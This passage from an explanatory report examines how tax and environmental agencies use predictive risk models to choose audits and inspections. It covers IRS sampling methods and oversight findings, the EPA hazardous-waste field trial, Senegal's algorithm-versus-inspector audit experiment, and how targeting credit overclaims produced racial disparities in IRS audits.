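| Greedy plus some random audits, estimate from the random ones alone | $41.3m | 38.3% | 4.3% | 37.4% |
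| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Bias is the average error across runs in the estimate of average unpaid tax, and spread is the standard deviation of that estimate across runs. In theory, random audits give an unbiased estimate, and Henderson and colleagues attribute the small biases in those rows to the small samples.

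Audits chosen by Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random audits, and the method's margins of error on revenue overlap with those of greedy selection. Its estimates were also about right on average, while those from greedy selection were biased by 16% because the model had too little data on ordinary returns. Making about a tenth of the audits random cut that bias by more than half, with little loss of revenue.

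An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong in a given year. Counting both bias and spread, the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling was typically off by about 25%, while greedy selection with some random audits, using the model's estimate, was off by about 10%. Averaging over several years reduces random error but not bias. If errors are independent from year to year and the bias stays the same, three years of the unbiased estimates would be more accurate than three years of estimates from greedy selection without random audits. The unbiased estimates would need about 15 years to become more accurate than those from greedy selection with random audits.

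A finance ministry that needed only this year's figure might reasonably prefer the biased estimate. Henderson and colleagues disagree, and call estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public uses. Their objection is a good one, because in practice nobody knows the size or direction of the bias. They suggest, as future work, using the model to reduce the variance of an unbiased estimate, which could give an agency the advantages of both.

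Greedy selection did surprisingly well on revenue. The researchers think this is because its predictions were so noisy that it audited many ordinary returns by mistake. They warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough with a larger population and more audits. Another method, which favours returns whose predictions are uncertain, audited more people with incomes above $1 million but didn't find more tax, possibly because the NRP has few such returns and its audits don't measure them well.

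In general, the methods that found more tax also audited richer people. Two limits of the simulation could affect this result. It counts only the unpaid tax that NRP examiners found, so it leaves out any they missed. It also uses old returns, so it doesn't account for people who would start reporting honestly, or hide income differently, in response to the IRS's new methods.

### Letting AI choose the research sample

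The IRS has been changing its random sample along similar lines. For tax year 2019 it selected 4,000 returns the traditional way and 4,000 with the help of AI models that predict the risk of non-compliance and the amount of tax at stake. To pick 1,500 of the AI-assisted returns, the IRS grouped returns by how much it might learn from them about new or rarely seen kinds of non-compliance, then drew at random within each group, so that every return had some chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because they were likely to produce a large change in tax.

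Only the first part is designed to represent all taxpayers. From 2006 to 2015, the IRS had between 12,500 and 14,200 random research audits a year for this purpose. By 2021 it had 1,500, plus 2,500 weighted towards risky returns. A sample about a ninth as large would have about three times the random error, if the design were otherwise equally efficient. Better grouping of returns may offset some of that increase.

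GAO found that the IRS dropped the traditional method after 2019, before it could compare the results, though it kept the ability to bring the method back. The IRS had no written evaluation plan, and its technical documents were too incomplete for an analyst to run the models independently. Officials explained these gaps by saying the project was a pilot.

IRS officials told GAO they would compare the samples on their no-change rates and the average tax adjustment. These are odd measures for a research sample, because a sample that seeks out risky returns will look better on both, but that does not make it better at measuring how much tax everyone else fails to pay. The comparison should also cover how accurate each sample's estimate is for the same number of audits.

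Small samples also give the IRS less detail where it needs it. The NRP used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. Small samples weaken the comparison between examiners too, because it generally requires each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income.

To fill the gaps, the IRS is exploring ways to combine NRP results with ordinary audits. This would bring back the selective labels problem that the random sample was supposed to solve. The IRS picks returns for ordinary audits because they look suspicious, and examiners check only some of the lines. A return may show no error in its rental income only because nobody checked that line. If the IRS knew each return's chance of an audit, weighting could correct for how it chose the returns. But weighting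 can't account for returns that had no chance of an audit, just as it can't account for map cells that no patrol visits.

Progress since then has been slow. By August 2025 the IRS had carried out three of the six recommendations in *Tax Gap* (2024), and all three concerned documentation, according to GAO's status list. The IRS had written an evaluation plan in October 2024 but was still developing part of the method. Its work on a process for validating the models was on hold in May 2025 because of other priorities. GAO's updates don't include results from the 2019 comparison.

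### Models that ignore audit results

For some ordinary audits, the IRS has removed past audit results from the model entirely. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, a May 2025 review by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), describes models that use only the returns people are filing now. The models estimate what each line of a return would normally be, given the other lines, and compare that with what the taxpayer reported. The larger the gap, the higher the risk score.

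The IRS uses one such model after DIF has picked an individual's return. The model gives an examiner the three most suspicious issues, and the examiner can ignore them or add others. Staff used to do this by hand, and often reached different conclusions about the same returns. The IRS tested the model against them in a controlled trial before adopting it. It also moved 14 people to audit work, which it estimates could bring in about $26 million a year in extra assessments.

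Two other models select returns. One scores companies with assets of $10 million to $250 million, and its scores help supply cases for training new examiners. The other flags outliers among large partnerships. The 82 partnerships it helped select for audit had average assets of more than $10 billion.

Leaving out audit results has two advantages. If the IRS audits more plumbers, the model does not rate plumbers differently, because it does not use the results of those audits. The model can also adapt quickly when a new tax law changes what people file, since it does not have to wait for audits to close.

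But an unusual return may be honest. A family with very large medical bills will look unusual every year, and without audit results the model can't learn that the bills were genuine. It can also miss kinds of cheating that are common. GAO estimates from NRP audits that 65% of people with income from their own unincorporated business under-reported it, by an average of about $13,500. If most plumbers leave out some cash income, a model fitted to plumbers' returns will treat the reduced figure as normal.

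In the one published result, the IRS tested a fourth model, which would choose which individuals to audit, and found that it would bring in more dollars per hour of work but have a higher no-change rate. This fits the pattern if large anomalies sometimes reveal large debts but often have innocent causes, though other explanations are possible. The IRS had not decided whether to use the model.

TIGTA recommended that the IRS feed audit results back into the models. For example, if an issue that the model flags repeatedly produces no extra tax, the IRS could stop flagging it. If examiners keep adding an issue that the model missed, and it keeps producing extra tax, the IRS could change the model to flag it.

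These are sensible proposals, but they restore the feedback loop. Once the model stops suggesting an issue, fewer examiners check it, and the IRS may not notice if people start cheating on it. Examiners can still add issues themselves, which provides some protection, but they are the same people who may have missed things in the first place.

For tax year 2021, the first audits began in October 2022 and the model last ran in February 2023, so only audits that finished within a few months could have influenced it. According to the IRS, audits that end in no change tend to close sooner. A model that learned from early results would therefore be trained on too many failures, and might stop flagging issues whose open audits would later have led to changes. The IRS would do better to wait until a whole year's audits have closed before updating the model, and to keep checking a few randomly chosen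 lines that the model had not flagged.

TIGTA also found that the IRS had no adequate process for checking whether the models do better than the methods they replaced. In fiscal 2015 to 2018, nearly 50% of audits of companies chosen by the older method ended with no change, a rate that should be easy to improve on. The IRS had no specific data on the results of the new method, and the partnership audits had not closed.

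Before launch, the IRS tested the company model on past audits instead of running a randomised trial. Audit results exist only for companies that were audited (the selective labels problem), so such a test can't show whether a new model is right to flag a company that the old methods always passed over, even though finding such companies is much of the reason for having a new model.

The IRS has begun reviewing a sample of partnership returns that its model rated as having no risk, which could reveal what the model misses. It agreed with TIGTA's recommendations on feedback and measurement, but said that carrying them out would depend on staffing and new Treasury guidance.

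### Fewer audits, less evidence

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. Part of the rise is due to better record-keeping, because 43 of the uses began before August 2022 but the IRS added them to its internal list only in 2023 or later. The list included 18 tools for tax compliance and fraud in operation and 25 in development.

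The IRS research division, which builds many of these systems and produces the tax gap estimates, lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about 10% of its staff, between January and May 2025. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its people. The IRS had no plan for replacing the skills it lost and was under a hiring freeze.

The list was also incomplete. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the tool would benefit the agency, and several AI tools that help build criminal cases were missing. A supplement from GAO (2026) gives the public details of only 57 uses, less than half of those listed. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, and its revised policy of February 2026 restored an independent expert review for its highest-impact uses.

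Most importantly for the feedback loop, officials told GAO that fewer enforcement staff would mean fewer audits and so fewer results, perhaps too few to train new models or to update old ones when tax law changes. One official said the IRS might not deploy a model for choosing audits because it might have nobody to do the audits. RegFollower (2026) reported in January that the National Taxpayer Advocate put the fall in the IRS's workforce at 27%.

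By September the number of AI uses at the IRS had grown again. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that a new review had found hundreds of them, including some the IRS had not yet assessed for risk.

Estimates of unpaid tax have fallen behind too. According to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, the update due in autumn 2025 is still delayed while the agency's chief executive reviews the data and method. Johnson, who set up an IRS research programme on detecting unreported tax, thinks a review may be justified but should not hold up publication. The most recent projection, $696 billion for tax year 2022, still rests partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

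Total revenue doesn't show how much tax audits miss. It rises with wages, profits and prices, so it could set a record even in a year when more people cheated. The IRS took in a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025 while its enforcement fell, according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *IRS received a record tax take of $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025* (2026).

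## Do forecasts find more violations than inspectors' own judgement?

A good way to compare a model with experienced staff is to let each choose cases, send inspectors to both lists and compare what they find. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this for hazardous-waste sites, the model's choices turned up severe violations far more often than the staff's did. In a similar test of company audits by Senegal's tax authority, the inspectors' choices did better than the risk score's. Before launching its company audit model, the IRS tested it on past audits, which is a weaker test because it could not show how the model would do on companies that nobody had audited.

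### Choosing hazardous-waste sites

The EPA targeted large quantity generators, which are factories, hospitals, laboratories and other sites that produce at least 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, or more than one kilogram of the most dangerous kind. According to DSSG, a data science fellowship, the agency used to choose sites based on inspectors' knowledge and government priorities. In 2015 it began working on a model with the University of Chicago's Energy & Environment Lab.

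In a talk, *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (2018), the lab's director, the economist Michael Greenstone, explained that the model drew on 15 years of records. Its tens of thousands of variables included each site's location, industry and history under this and other environmental laws. It used decision trees, which sort sites by a series of yes-or-no questions. A sample tree in the talk starts with whether a site had an inspection last year, followed by whether it broke the rules in the last five years or shipped more than five tons of waste. The risk score is the likelihood that an inspection would find a severe violation.

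The lab trained the model on records from 2000 to 2013, used it to predict 2014, and compared the predictions with what inspectors had found that year. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, the paper on the project, reports an estimated 46% gain in the hit rate.

That estimate had a serious weakness. The records covered only about 2% of sites, and the EPA had not picked those sites at random, so the model could have looked better than it was. Suppose 100 sites look equally risky in the records, and inspectors visited 20 of them because neighbours had complained. If 10 of the 20 had severe violations, a model without data on the complaints would predict severe violations at half of all such sites. The rate among the other 80 might be only a tenth, and inspectors who followed the model there would find far fewer violations than it predicted.

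The estimate could also have been too low. If some of the worst offenders were sites that inspectors had never thought to visit, a test on old records would not have counted them among the violators the model found. More old records of the same kind would not have shown which error was larger.

According to the UChicago E&E Lab, the regulators remained unconvinced even though the model had beaten their historical hit rate, so the lab proposed what it calls a "horse race".

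### The field test

The comparison ran from fiscal 2017 to 2019 across the EPA's regional offices. The model and the EPA each picked their top sites from the large generators eligible for inspection in a given year. Meckel, an academic at the University of California, San Diego, who presented the study, says that each chose half of the sites.

By October 2018, inspectors had found severe violations at 22% of the sites the EPA chose and 40% of those the model chose. The paper gives the final gain as 79%, while the lab's later summaries give 82%, which matches the 22% and 40% rates. Both are well above the 46% from the old records, so the selection of those records had made the model look worse than it was.

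Greenstone used the preliminary rates to estimate what the model could do nationwide. The EPA made about 1,190 hazardous-waste inspections in fiscal 2017. He calculated that with the model it could have found 214 more severe violators, or made 535 fewer inspections and still found as many as it did. Both figures depend on the model's hit rate staying at 40% however many sites it chose. The rate would probably have fallen, because the model picked its riskiest sites first and a longer list would have included lower-ranked ones. A longer list would also have replaced the EPA's own best choices, so a severe violation that inspectors would have found through a tip-off might have gone unnoticed.

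The test also measured only what inspectors found, not whether sites handled their waste more safely afterwards. Harcourt objected to judging enforcement by its hit rate for this reason.

EPA staff described the experiment as their enforcement programme's first rigorous experimental test of a predictive targeting model. The agency then sent new scores to its regions and the states for their fiscal 2021 inspection plans, and planned to release later scores through its online enforcement database, ECHO. It presents the scores as optional guidance to combine with inspectors' experience. According to the lab's website, the EPA now uses the model to help choose hazardous-waste sites nationwide, and the agency has set up a National Targeting Center to offer similar models to regional and state regulators.

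The model's success made the comparison harder to repeat, because once staff everywhere can see the scores, the EPA no longer has a list of sites chosen without them. The model's hit rate might fall because the model got worse or because the sites improved. The agency could tell which by having a few offices choose some of their sites without the scores each year.

### Half of Senegal's audits

Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal chose all the firms they audited. They had rules of thumb, such as avoiding firms with low turnover or a recent audit, but no formula. The tax authority then agreed to use a risk score to select about half of the yearly audit programme.

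*How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) explains the score, a formula that anyone at the tax office could work through. The researchers combined each firm's tax returns with customs records, payments from the state and reports from trading partners. Four indicators measured discrepancies, such as a firm declaring less turnover than its imports implied. Another six measured anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. Larger discrepancies and anomalies earned a firm more points. Discrepancies counted for more than anomalies, because an anomaly may only mean that a firm had a bad year or poor managers. The score was the weighted total over four years of returns.

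The formula was not trained on past audits, partly because the authority had few digitised results. The researchers tried a random forest early on. It predicted past evasion about as well as the formula did, and inspectors would have found it much harder to understand.

Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr set out the first year's plan in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (2018), their public trial registration. Inspectors proposed their cases without seeing the algorithm's list. The researchers then took the same number of firms from the top of the algorithm's ranking in each tax office. The plan had 317 full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and 798 short audits, which one inspector does from the office. The researchers also drew 202 firms at random for the short audits.

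The latest version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (2025), by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports that audits an algorithm selected were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those inspectors selected, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. The algorithm also did not reduce corruption, although one argument for taking the choice away from inspectors is that discretion gives them openings for bribes.

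These figures have changed a good deal between versions, and several are still in circulation.

| Version | How often the algorithm's audits went ahead | Evasion they detected |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022, preliminary | 4 points less often | About the same share of turnover |
| 2024 talk | Less often | A similar amount |
| 2025, earlier abstracts | 18 points less often | 89% less |
| Latest | 17 points less often | 47% less |

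The 89% still appears in an earlier World Bank abstract and in a version from the research network CEPR. The 47% is the one to use, because it appears in the World Bank's current abstract and in Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues' *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026), which contains the code and documentation behind the results. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) checked *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* for the World Bank by rerunning that code on the confidential data, and they reproduced every table and figure in the main text. Their check shows that the results follow from the data and code, but not that the researchers chose the best analysis, and a number that changed from 89% to 47% is presumably sensitive to such choices. Still, no version of the paper reports a significant overall advantage for the algorithm.

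### Why the results differ

The trials asked a similar question under very different conditions.

| | Hazardous waste, United States | Company audits, Senegal |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the score | 15 years of records, including inspection results | A formula with weights set by hand |
| Measure of success | Share of visits that found a severe violation | Amount of evasion detected |
| Who competed with the score | EPA regional staff | The inspectors who also did the audits |
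| Result | Hit rate 79% higher for the model | 47% less evasion for the algorithm |

Data quality explains part of the gap. Only about 28% of Senegal's taxpayers had any third-party records to compare with their returns. In the preliminary results, audits selected by the algorithm were more likely than those selected by inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with such records, and less likely at firms without them. Among lawyers, doctors and other professionals, the algorithm's selections also found more evasion relative to turnover than the inspectors' did. The latest version of the paper estimates that machine learning would have raised the evasion detected only moderately.

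Another Senegalese trial suggests that an algorithm's accuracy depends on the quality of its data. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared officials with algorithms at valuing property in Dakar for a new tax register of more than 41,600 properties. Professional assessors valued a sample as a benchmark. An algorithm that used details officials had collected cut the average error by 45% compared with officials' own valuations. One that used only remotely collected data, such as satellite images, did better still, cutting it by 56%, because officials had entered some of the details wrongly.

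Knebelmann and colleagues had nearly 5,000 professional valuations to calibrate their algorithms on, whereas the audit researchers had no list of firms known to be cheating. They also describe the tax inspectors in the audit trial as highly skilled, while the officials valuing property didn't know the market well, which made them easier for an algorithm to outperform.

The inspectors in the audit trial clearly had useful knowledge. The firms they chose had 50% to 80% more revenue on average than the algorithm's, and a bigger firm owes more at the same rate of evasion. The algorithm treated low declared turnover as a warning sign, which steered it towards smaller firms, so it was partly selecting for something other than large sums of unpaid tax. Inspectors also tend to specialise in a sector or an area, and may hear about firms that look fine on paper. But they may also have chosen cases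 they already knew how to win, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

Habits like these create a feedback loop even without software. An inspector who avoids small firms never learns which of them cheat, and gets little practice at catching those that do.

### When staff don't carry out the model's choices

Inspectors carried out the audits the algorithm selected, and they knew which cases came from outside because their spreadsheets labelled them "New methods". The researchers put each inspector's short audits in random order, and the head of the tax authority urged staff to follow that order, but nobody could force them to. The researchers also could not legally change inspectors' pay incentives.

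Audits that never took place could explain the whole shortfall only if inspectors carried out no more than about 36% of their own cases. This assumes that the 47% counts those audits as finding nothing, and that the algorithm's cases were otherwise as good as the inspectors'. If inspectors carried out 60% of their own cases, the 17-point gap in completion rates would explain a shortfall of 28%, and the rest of the 47% would have to come from weaker cases or less thorough audits.

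*Intelligent taxation and AI*, an overview from the International Growth Centre, a research body that advises governments, cites the Senegal trial as evidence that the main bottleneck is implementation. That may give the algorithm's score too much credit, because inspectors could have skipped its cases out of resentment or because they could see that there was little to find. In the preliminary results, they were less likely to start the algorithm's audits even when the firms were of similar size, but inspectors look at more than firm size.

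The random audits help separate the two explanations. They carried the same "New methods" label as the algorithm's short audits, so inspectors could not tell the two groups apart. If inspectors disliked outside cases, that would lower the results of both groups equally, and any difference between them would show what the score adds over random selection.

Other countries have had the same trouble turning forecasts into results. IGC cites research from an Indian state where machine learning accurately identified "ghost firms", fake suppliers that sell false tax deductions, without necessarily improving enforcement. The models had learned from proxies that did not always match what the law could punish, and audit teams were short of resources. In Peru, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) ran an experiment at the environmental enforcement agency in which automated assignment replaced managers'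 decisions about which analyst got which case. The share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts.

The gains can be large where staff follow the scores. According to IGC, results from Paraguay suggest that a customs risk algorithm would raise the share of inspected shipments with fraud from 18% to 73% while cutting full inspections by about 70%. Where 100 inspections used to find 18 frauds, 30 would find about 22.

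The EPA's experiment included inspections of the sites the model chose, so its result measures how good those choices were. The Senegal result measures the model's choices together with the staff's willingness to act on them. An agency deciding whether to buy a risk score needs both measures.

### A sevenfold gain on paper

Most claims for predictive targeting are based on records alone. Regulators oversee more than 300,000 sites under the US Clean Water Act and inspect less than 10% of them each year. In a study published in 2018, for example, three researchers at Stanford University used past inspections to predict each site's chance of failing one. They then reassigned inspections, on paper, to the sites with the highest risk, and estimated that this could detect more than seven times as many violations as current practice.

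They also considered the limits a real agency faces. Inspection budgets differ between states, and an inspector in one state can't be sent to another just because its plants look riskier. Operators could also manipulate the data they report to look safe, so in some versions every site kept a minimum chance of inspection, however low its score. With such limits, the estimated gain fell from sevenfold to double.

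A guaranteed minimum costs some detection, but it means that no operator can be sure of being left alone. It also works as exploration.

Even the doubling depends on predictions for sites that nobody inspected. This is the selective labels problem again, and choosing the sites with the highest predictions makes it worse. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a 10% chance of failing, but a model using noisy data estimates their risks at anywhere from 2% to 30%. Inspectors visit the 50 plants with the highest estimates, which average 28%. The model predicts 14 failures among them, but the inspectors find about five, the same as if they had chosen plants at random.

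The hazardous-waste trial shows that estimates from records can also be too low. But its field result was less than twice the estimate, and it gives no reason to expect that a sevenfold gain estimated for another programme would hold up in a field test. The Stanford estimates are still a reason to run one.

### When every large site gets a visit

Hazardous-waste inspectors cannot choose sites by risk score alone. The EPA expects each state to inspect 20% of its large generators a year, so that every one gets a visit within five years. The EPA inspector general's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026) found that the EPA and the states inspected 5,499 of 6,827 large generators, or 81%, from 2020 to 2024.

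Of the 38 states and territories that had committed to the standard plan, 15 inspected every large generator, while Maine inspected only 46%. Another 15 had the EPA's approval for a different plan in at least one year, which let them shift effort to other sites such as smaller generators. They averaged 65% coverage of large generators. The figures leave out California, whose inspection data had gaps, and 6,532 sites that called themselves large generators but did not consistently produce enough waste to qualify. The pandemic also cut inspections in the early years.

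The difference between the 81% and the roughly 2% of sites covered by the model's records is probably mostly due to who did the inspecting. The EPA led just 8% of the 8,800 inspections in those five years, or around 140 a year, which is about 2% of the large generators. States did nearly all the rest.

A coverage rule weakens the feedback loop because a site with a mistakenly low score waits at most five years for an inspection. The rule also keeps inspections from concentrating on a few sites, the way patrols did in the urn model.

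The drawback is that the model has less to decide. Suppose a state has 100 sites, 30 of which break the rules every year until they are inspected, and it inspects 20 sites a year. In random order, it finds an average of six violators a year. With a perfect ranking, it finds 20 in the first year and the other ten in the second. Either way it finds all 30 within five years, so the model's contribution is to find them sooner, in year 1.3 on average instead of year 3. That matters if the sites are leaking solvents in the meantime, but it would not change the five-year hit rate.

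Return visits leave more room for targeting. The 8,800 inspections reached 5,499 sites, so 3,301 inspections, more than a third, were repeats. Reaching all 6,827 sites with the same number of inspections would have left only 1,973 repeats, or 22%. But without any repeats, a site could relax for several years after an inspection.

The records still have gaps. The sites that inspectors reached produced about 94% of the ordinary hazardous waste and 95% of the most dangerous kind, so the 1,328 they missed were mostly small producers by the standards of the group. A model will have the least data on sites like these. The EPA sets no specific inspection targets for small and very small generators, so records on them depend much more on which ones inspectors choose to visit.

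There is also some evidence that regular inspections help at sites that look safe. A 2005 law requires an inspection of underground fuel tanks at least every three years. An EPA study of Louisiana and Arkansas found that more frequent inspections improved compliance, and that the effect was larger at sites that had passed their last inspection than at those that had failed. This is the pattern Harcourt warned about, in which the riskiest targets respond least. Results from the workplace safety lottery suggested the opposite, so an agency would be unwise to assume either pattern without checking its own records.

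### Will inspectors use the scores?

The Chicago partnership's next trial is meant to test how inspectors use risk scores under the Clean Air Act. *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes the plan on the website of J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The researchers built the model at the EPA's request and estimate that it could almost double the rate at which inspections detect violations. That figure is a forecast of the model's performance, like the 46% for hazardous waste before the earlier trial.

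The planned trial would give inspectors access to the scores in stages, in randomised order, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison group. Surveys and interviews at the start and end would record how inspectors' beliefs and strategies changed, and what discouraged them from using the scores. J-PAL lists the trial under its Winter 2026 funding round and gives no results yet.

Results from Senegal are a reason to be cautious about what the trial will find. For some short audits, the researchers gave inspectors either the main risks the algorithm had flagged or the firm's data in a simple format. In the preliminary results, this made inspectors more likely to start an audit but did not significantly increase what they found. The updated abstracts do not mention this part of the experiment.

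The Clean Air Act trial has an advantage over both earlier trials because it will measure success with satellite data as well as the agency's own records. The researchers may therefore be able to see whether better targeting leads to cleaner air.

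## How does the choice of what to predict decide who is inspected?

The EPA's hazardous-waste model scores sites by their chance of a severe violation. If its designers had chosen a different target variable (the quantity a model predicts), such as the chance of any violation or the tons of mishandled waste, inspectors would have visited different sites. When groups of people tend to break different rules, the choice of target can send most inspections to one group, even without a feedback loop. A feedback loop can then keep the pattern in place, because inspectors mostly record the kind of violation they were looking for.

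The best-documented case is American tax audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the IRS, which does not record race, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The paper traces much of the gap to a policy decision to prioritize finding wrongly claimed tax credits over other kinds of unpaid tax.

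### Estimating race from names and addresses

Elzayn and colleagues had data on about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and about 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns. They estimated the probability that each filer was Black from the filer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Mortgage applications show how common each first name is in each racial group, and census data show the same for surnames and for neighbourhoods of 600 to 3,000 people.

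Suppose 12% of filers are Black, so the odds that a filer picked at random is Black are 12 to 88, or 0.136. Suppose also that a particular filer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the filer's neighbourhood. The odds that this filer is Black are then 0.136 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 3.3, a probability of 77%.

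Multiplying like this assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. So the researchers checked the estimates against voter records from North Carolina, where most voters have stated their race. They matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to these records, and the estimates generally agreed with the stated race.

They then calculated the audit gap in two ways. The first counts a filer with a 77% probability of being Black as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. This can understate the gap. If everyone in a place had an estimate of 50%, both groups would appear to have the same audit rate even if every audit fell on a Black resident. The second fits a straight line through the audit rates at different probabilities and compares its two ends. This overstates the gap if people with high estimates face more audits for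 some other reason, such as low income. Both errors appeared in the North Carolina data in the expected directions, so the true gap should lie between the two results.

The probabilistic estimate puts audit rates at 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Linear regression gives a gap of 1.34 points. Estimates for four other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

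Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), and the IRS audited claimants more than four times as often as other people. This accounts for only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. Around 70% of the gap came from differences among claimants, though other ways of splitting it put that share anywhere from 32% to 83%. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants, and the difference was especially large among unmarried men who claimed dependants, at more than four percentage points.

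### Credits or unpaid tax

Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had understated their tax by similar amounts, so differences in unpaid tax don't fully explain the gap.

To find out why, they tested other rules for choosing returns, using the returns that claimed the EITC among nearly 72,000 random IRS audits. Each rule in the table picks 1.45% of claimants, the same share that the IRS audited. Two rules use the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance, and two use a random forest's predictions. Unpaid tax includes wrongly claimed credits.

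| Rule for choosing among EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average unpaid tax found per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS's actual choices, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | not compared |
| Largest credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Most unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Most predicted unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

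Changing the predictive model's target from credits to all unpaid tax raises the amount found per audit by 71%. It also reverses the racial gap, since Black claimants would then be audited at about a quarter of the rate of others.

The reason is that Black claimants and other claimants tend to make different mistakes. Examiners disallowed at least one dependant on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants'. A wrongly claimed child can be expensive, but the EITC is capped (at $6,143 in 2014), while there is no cap on how much business income someone can hide. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

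The IRS's main tool for choosing which EITC returns to audit, the Dependent Database, compares claims with records such as birth certificates and custody decisions. According to public documents, it is meant to find people who do not qualify for credits. The full formula is confidential, but the rule that targets predicted overclaims produces nearly the same racial gap as the IRS's actual choices, so the choice to target overclaims is probably an important cause of the gap.

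The choice of what to predict is only one cause of the gap. Among claimants, the actual gap was 1.96 points, but selecting those with the largest true overclaims would produce a gap of only 1.08. Errors in predicting who has overclaimed probably account for some of the rest. For example, birth records for children on Black taxpayers' returns are more likely to lack the father's details, so a father may have more trouble proving that he is entitled to claim his child.

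### How a loop keeps the pattern

The simulated models produced a racial gap even though they learned only from random audits, so the gap could not have come from the models reinforcing their own earlier choices. An agency that retrained its model on ordinary audits would also risk that feedback.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 claimants, and 20% of each group understate their tax. Those in the first group do it by wrongly claiming children, and those in the second by hiding business income. The agency audits 100 people from each group but checks only the claims for children. It finds 20 errors in the first group and none in the second, so the next model assigns all 200 audits to the first group, where examiners find 40 errors. The agency's hit rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, but it still has no information about the hidden income.

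Mail audits can make such records even less reliable. The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by post, and it generally disallows the credit if nobody replies by the deadline. Elzayn and colleagues point out that silence doesn't necessarily mean the claim was false, and that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. In a model trained on those results, an unanswered letter would count as evidence of cheating.

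### What a different target would cost

Audits of EITC claimants with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370 each in examiners' time, against $23 for other claimants, because business income takes longer to audit than a child's address takes to check. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that targeting all unpaid tax would raise the share of these business-income audits from 3% to 93%. At those costs, the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33, and the amount found per audit would rise by about $4,200.

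That is worthwhile if the IRS has the money. On a fixed budget, it could do only about a tenth as many audits and would have to find roughly $61,000 in each to match the total from the credit audits. Auditing only the top of the list would raise the average, but probably not to $61,000. The researchers accept that the change would require fewer audits of claimants in the short term.

A cheaper compromise is to target all unpaid tax while keeping the share of business audits at its current level. This still selected Black taxpayers less often than targeting credits did. The IRS could also check more business expenses by post, which it later tried.

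### What the IRS changed, and whether it lasted

In a September 2023 letter to Congress, IRS commissioner Danny Werfel accepted the general findings and promised substantially fewer mail audits focused on credits (Werfel 2023). The IRS had also adjusted how its risk score used information about where children live, and it planned to try two other ways of choosing returns to audit.

TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports that the responsible division started 86,521 EITC audits that year, down 53% from 183,607. Its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107, so its total hardly changed. Halving the number of EITC audits would roughly halve the percentage-point racial gap in audit rates, but the ratio between the groups' rates would stay the same unless selection also improved.

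It is not clear whether the selection improved. The new score still ran through the Dependent Database. One of two pilots was a machine-learning model meant to be tested against the database at finding ineligible claims. The other, which began in August 2024, used mail audits to check business expenses on returns claiming credits, based on the suggestion that a broader target would find more tax with less disparity. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

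Outsiders could not tell whether the changes were working either. Advisers called them promising in the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), but said there was too little data to assess them. FedScoop's *IRS's AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias* reported that GAO had found no evidence of a comprehensive review of the database's rules and filters.

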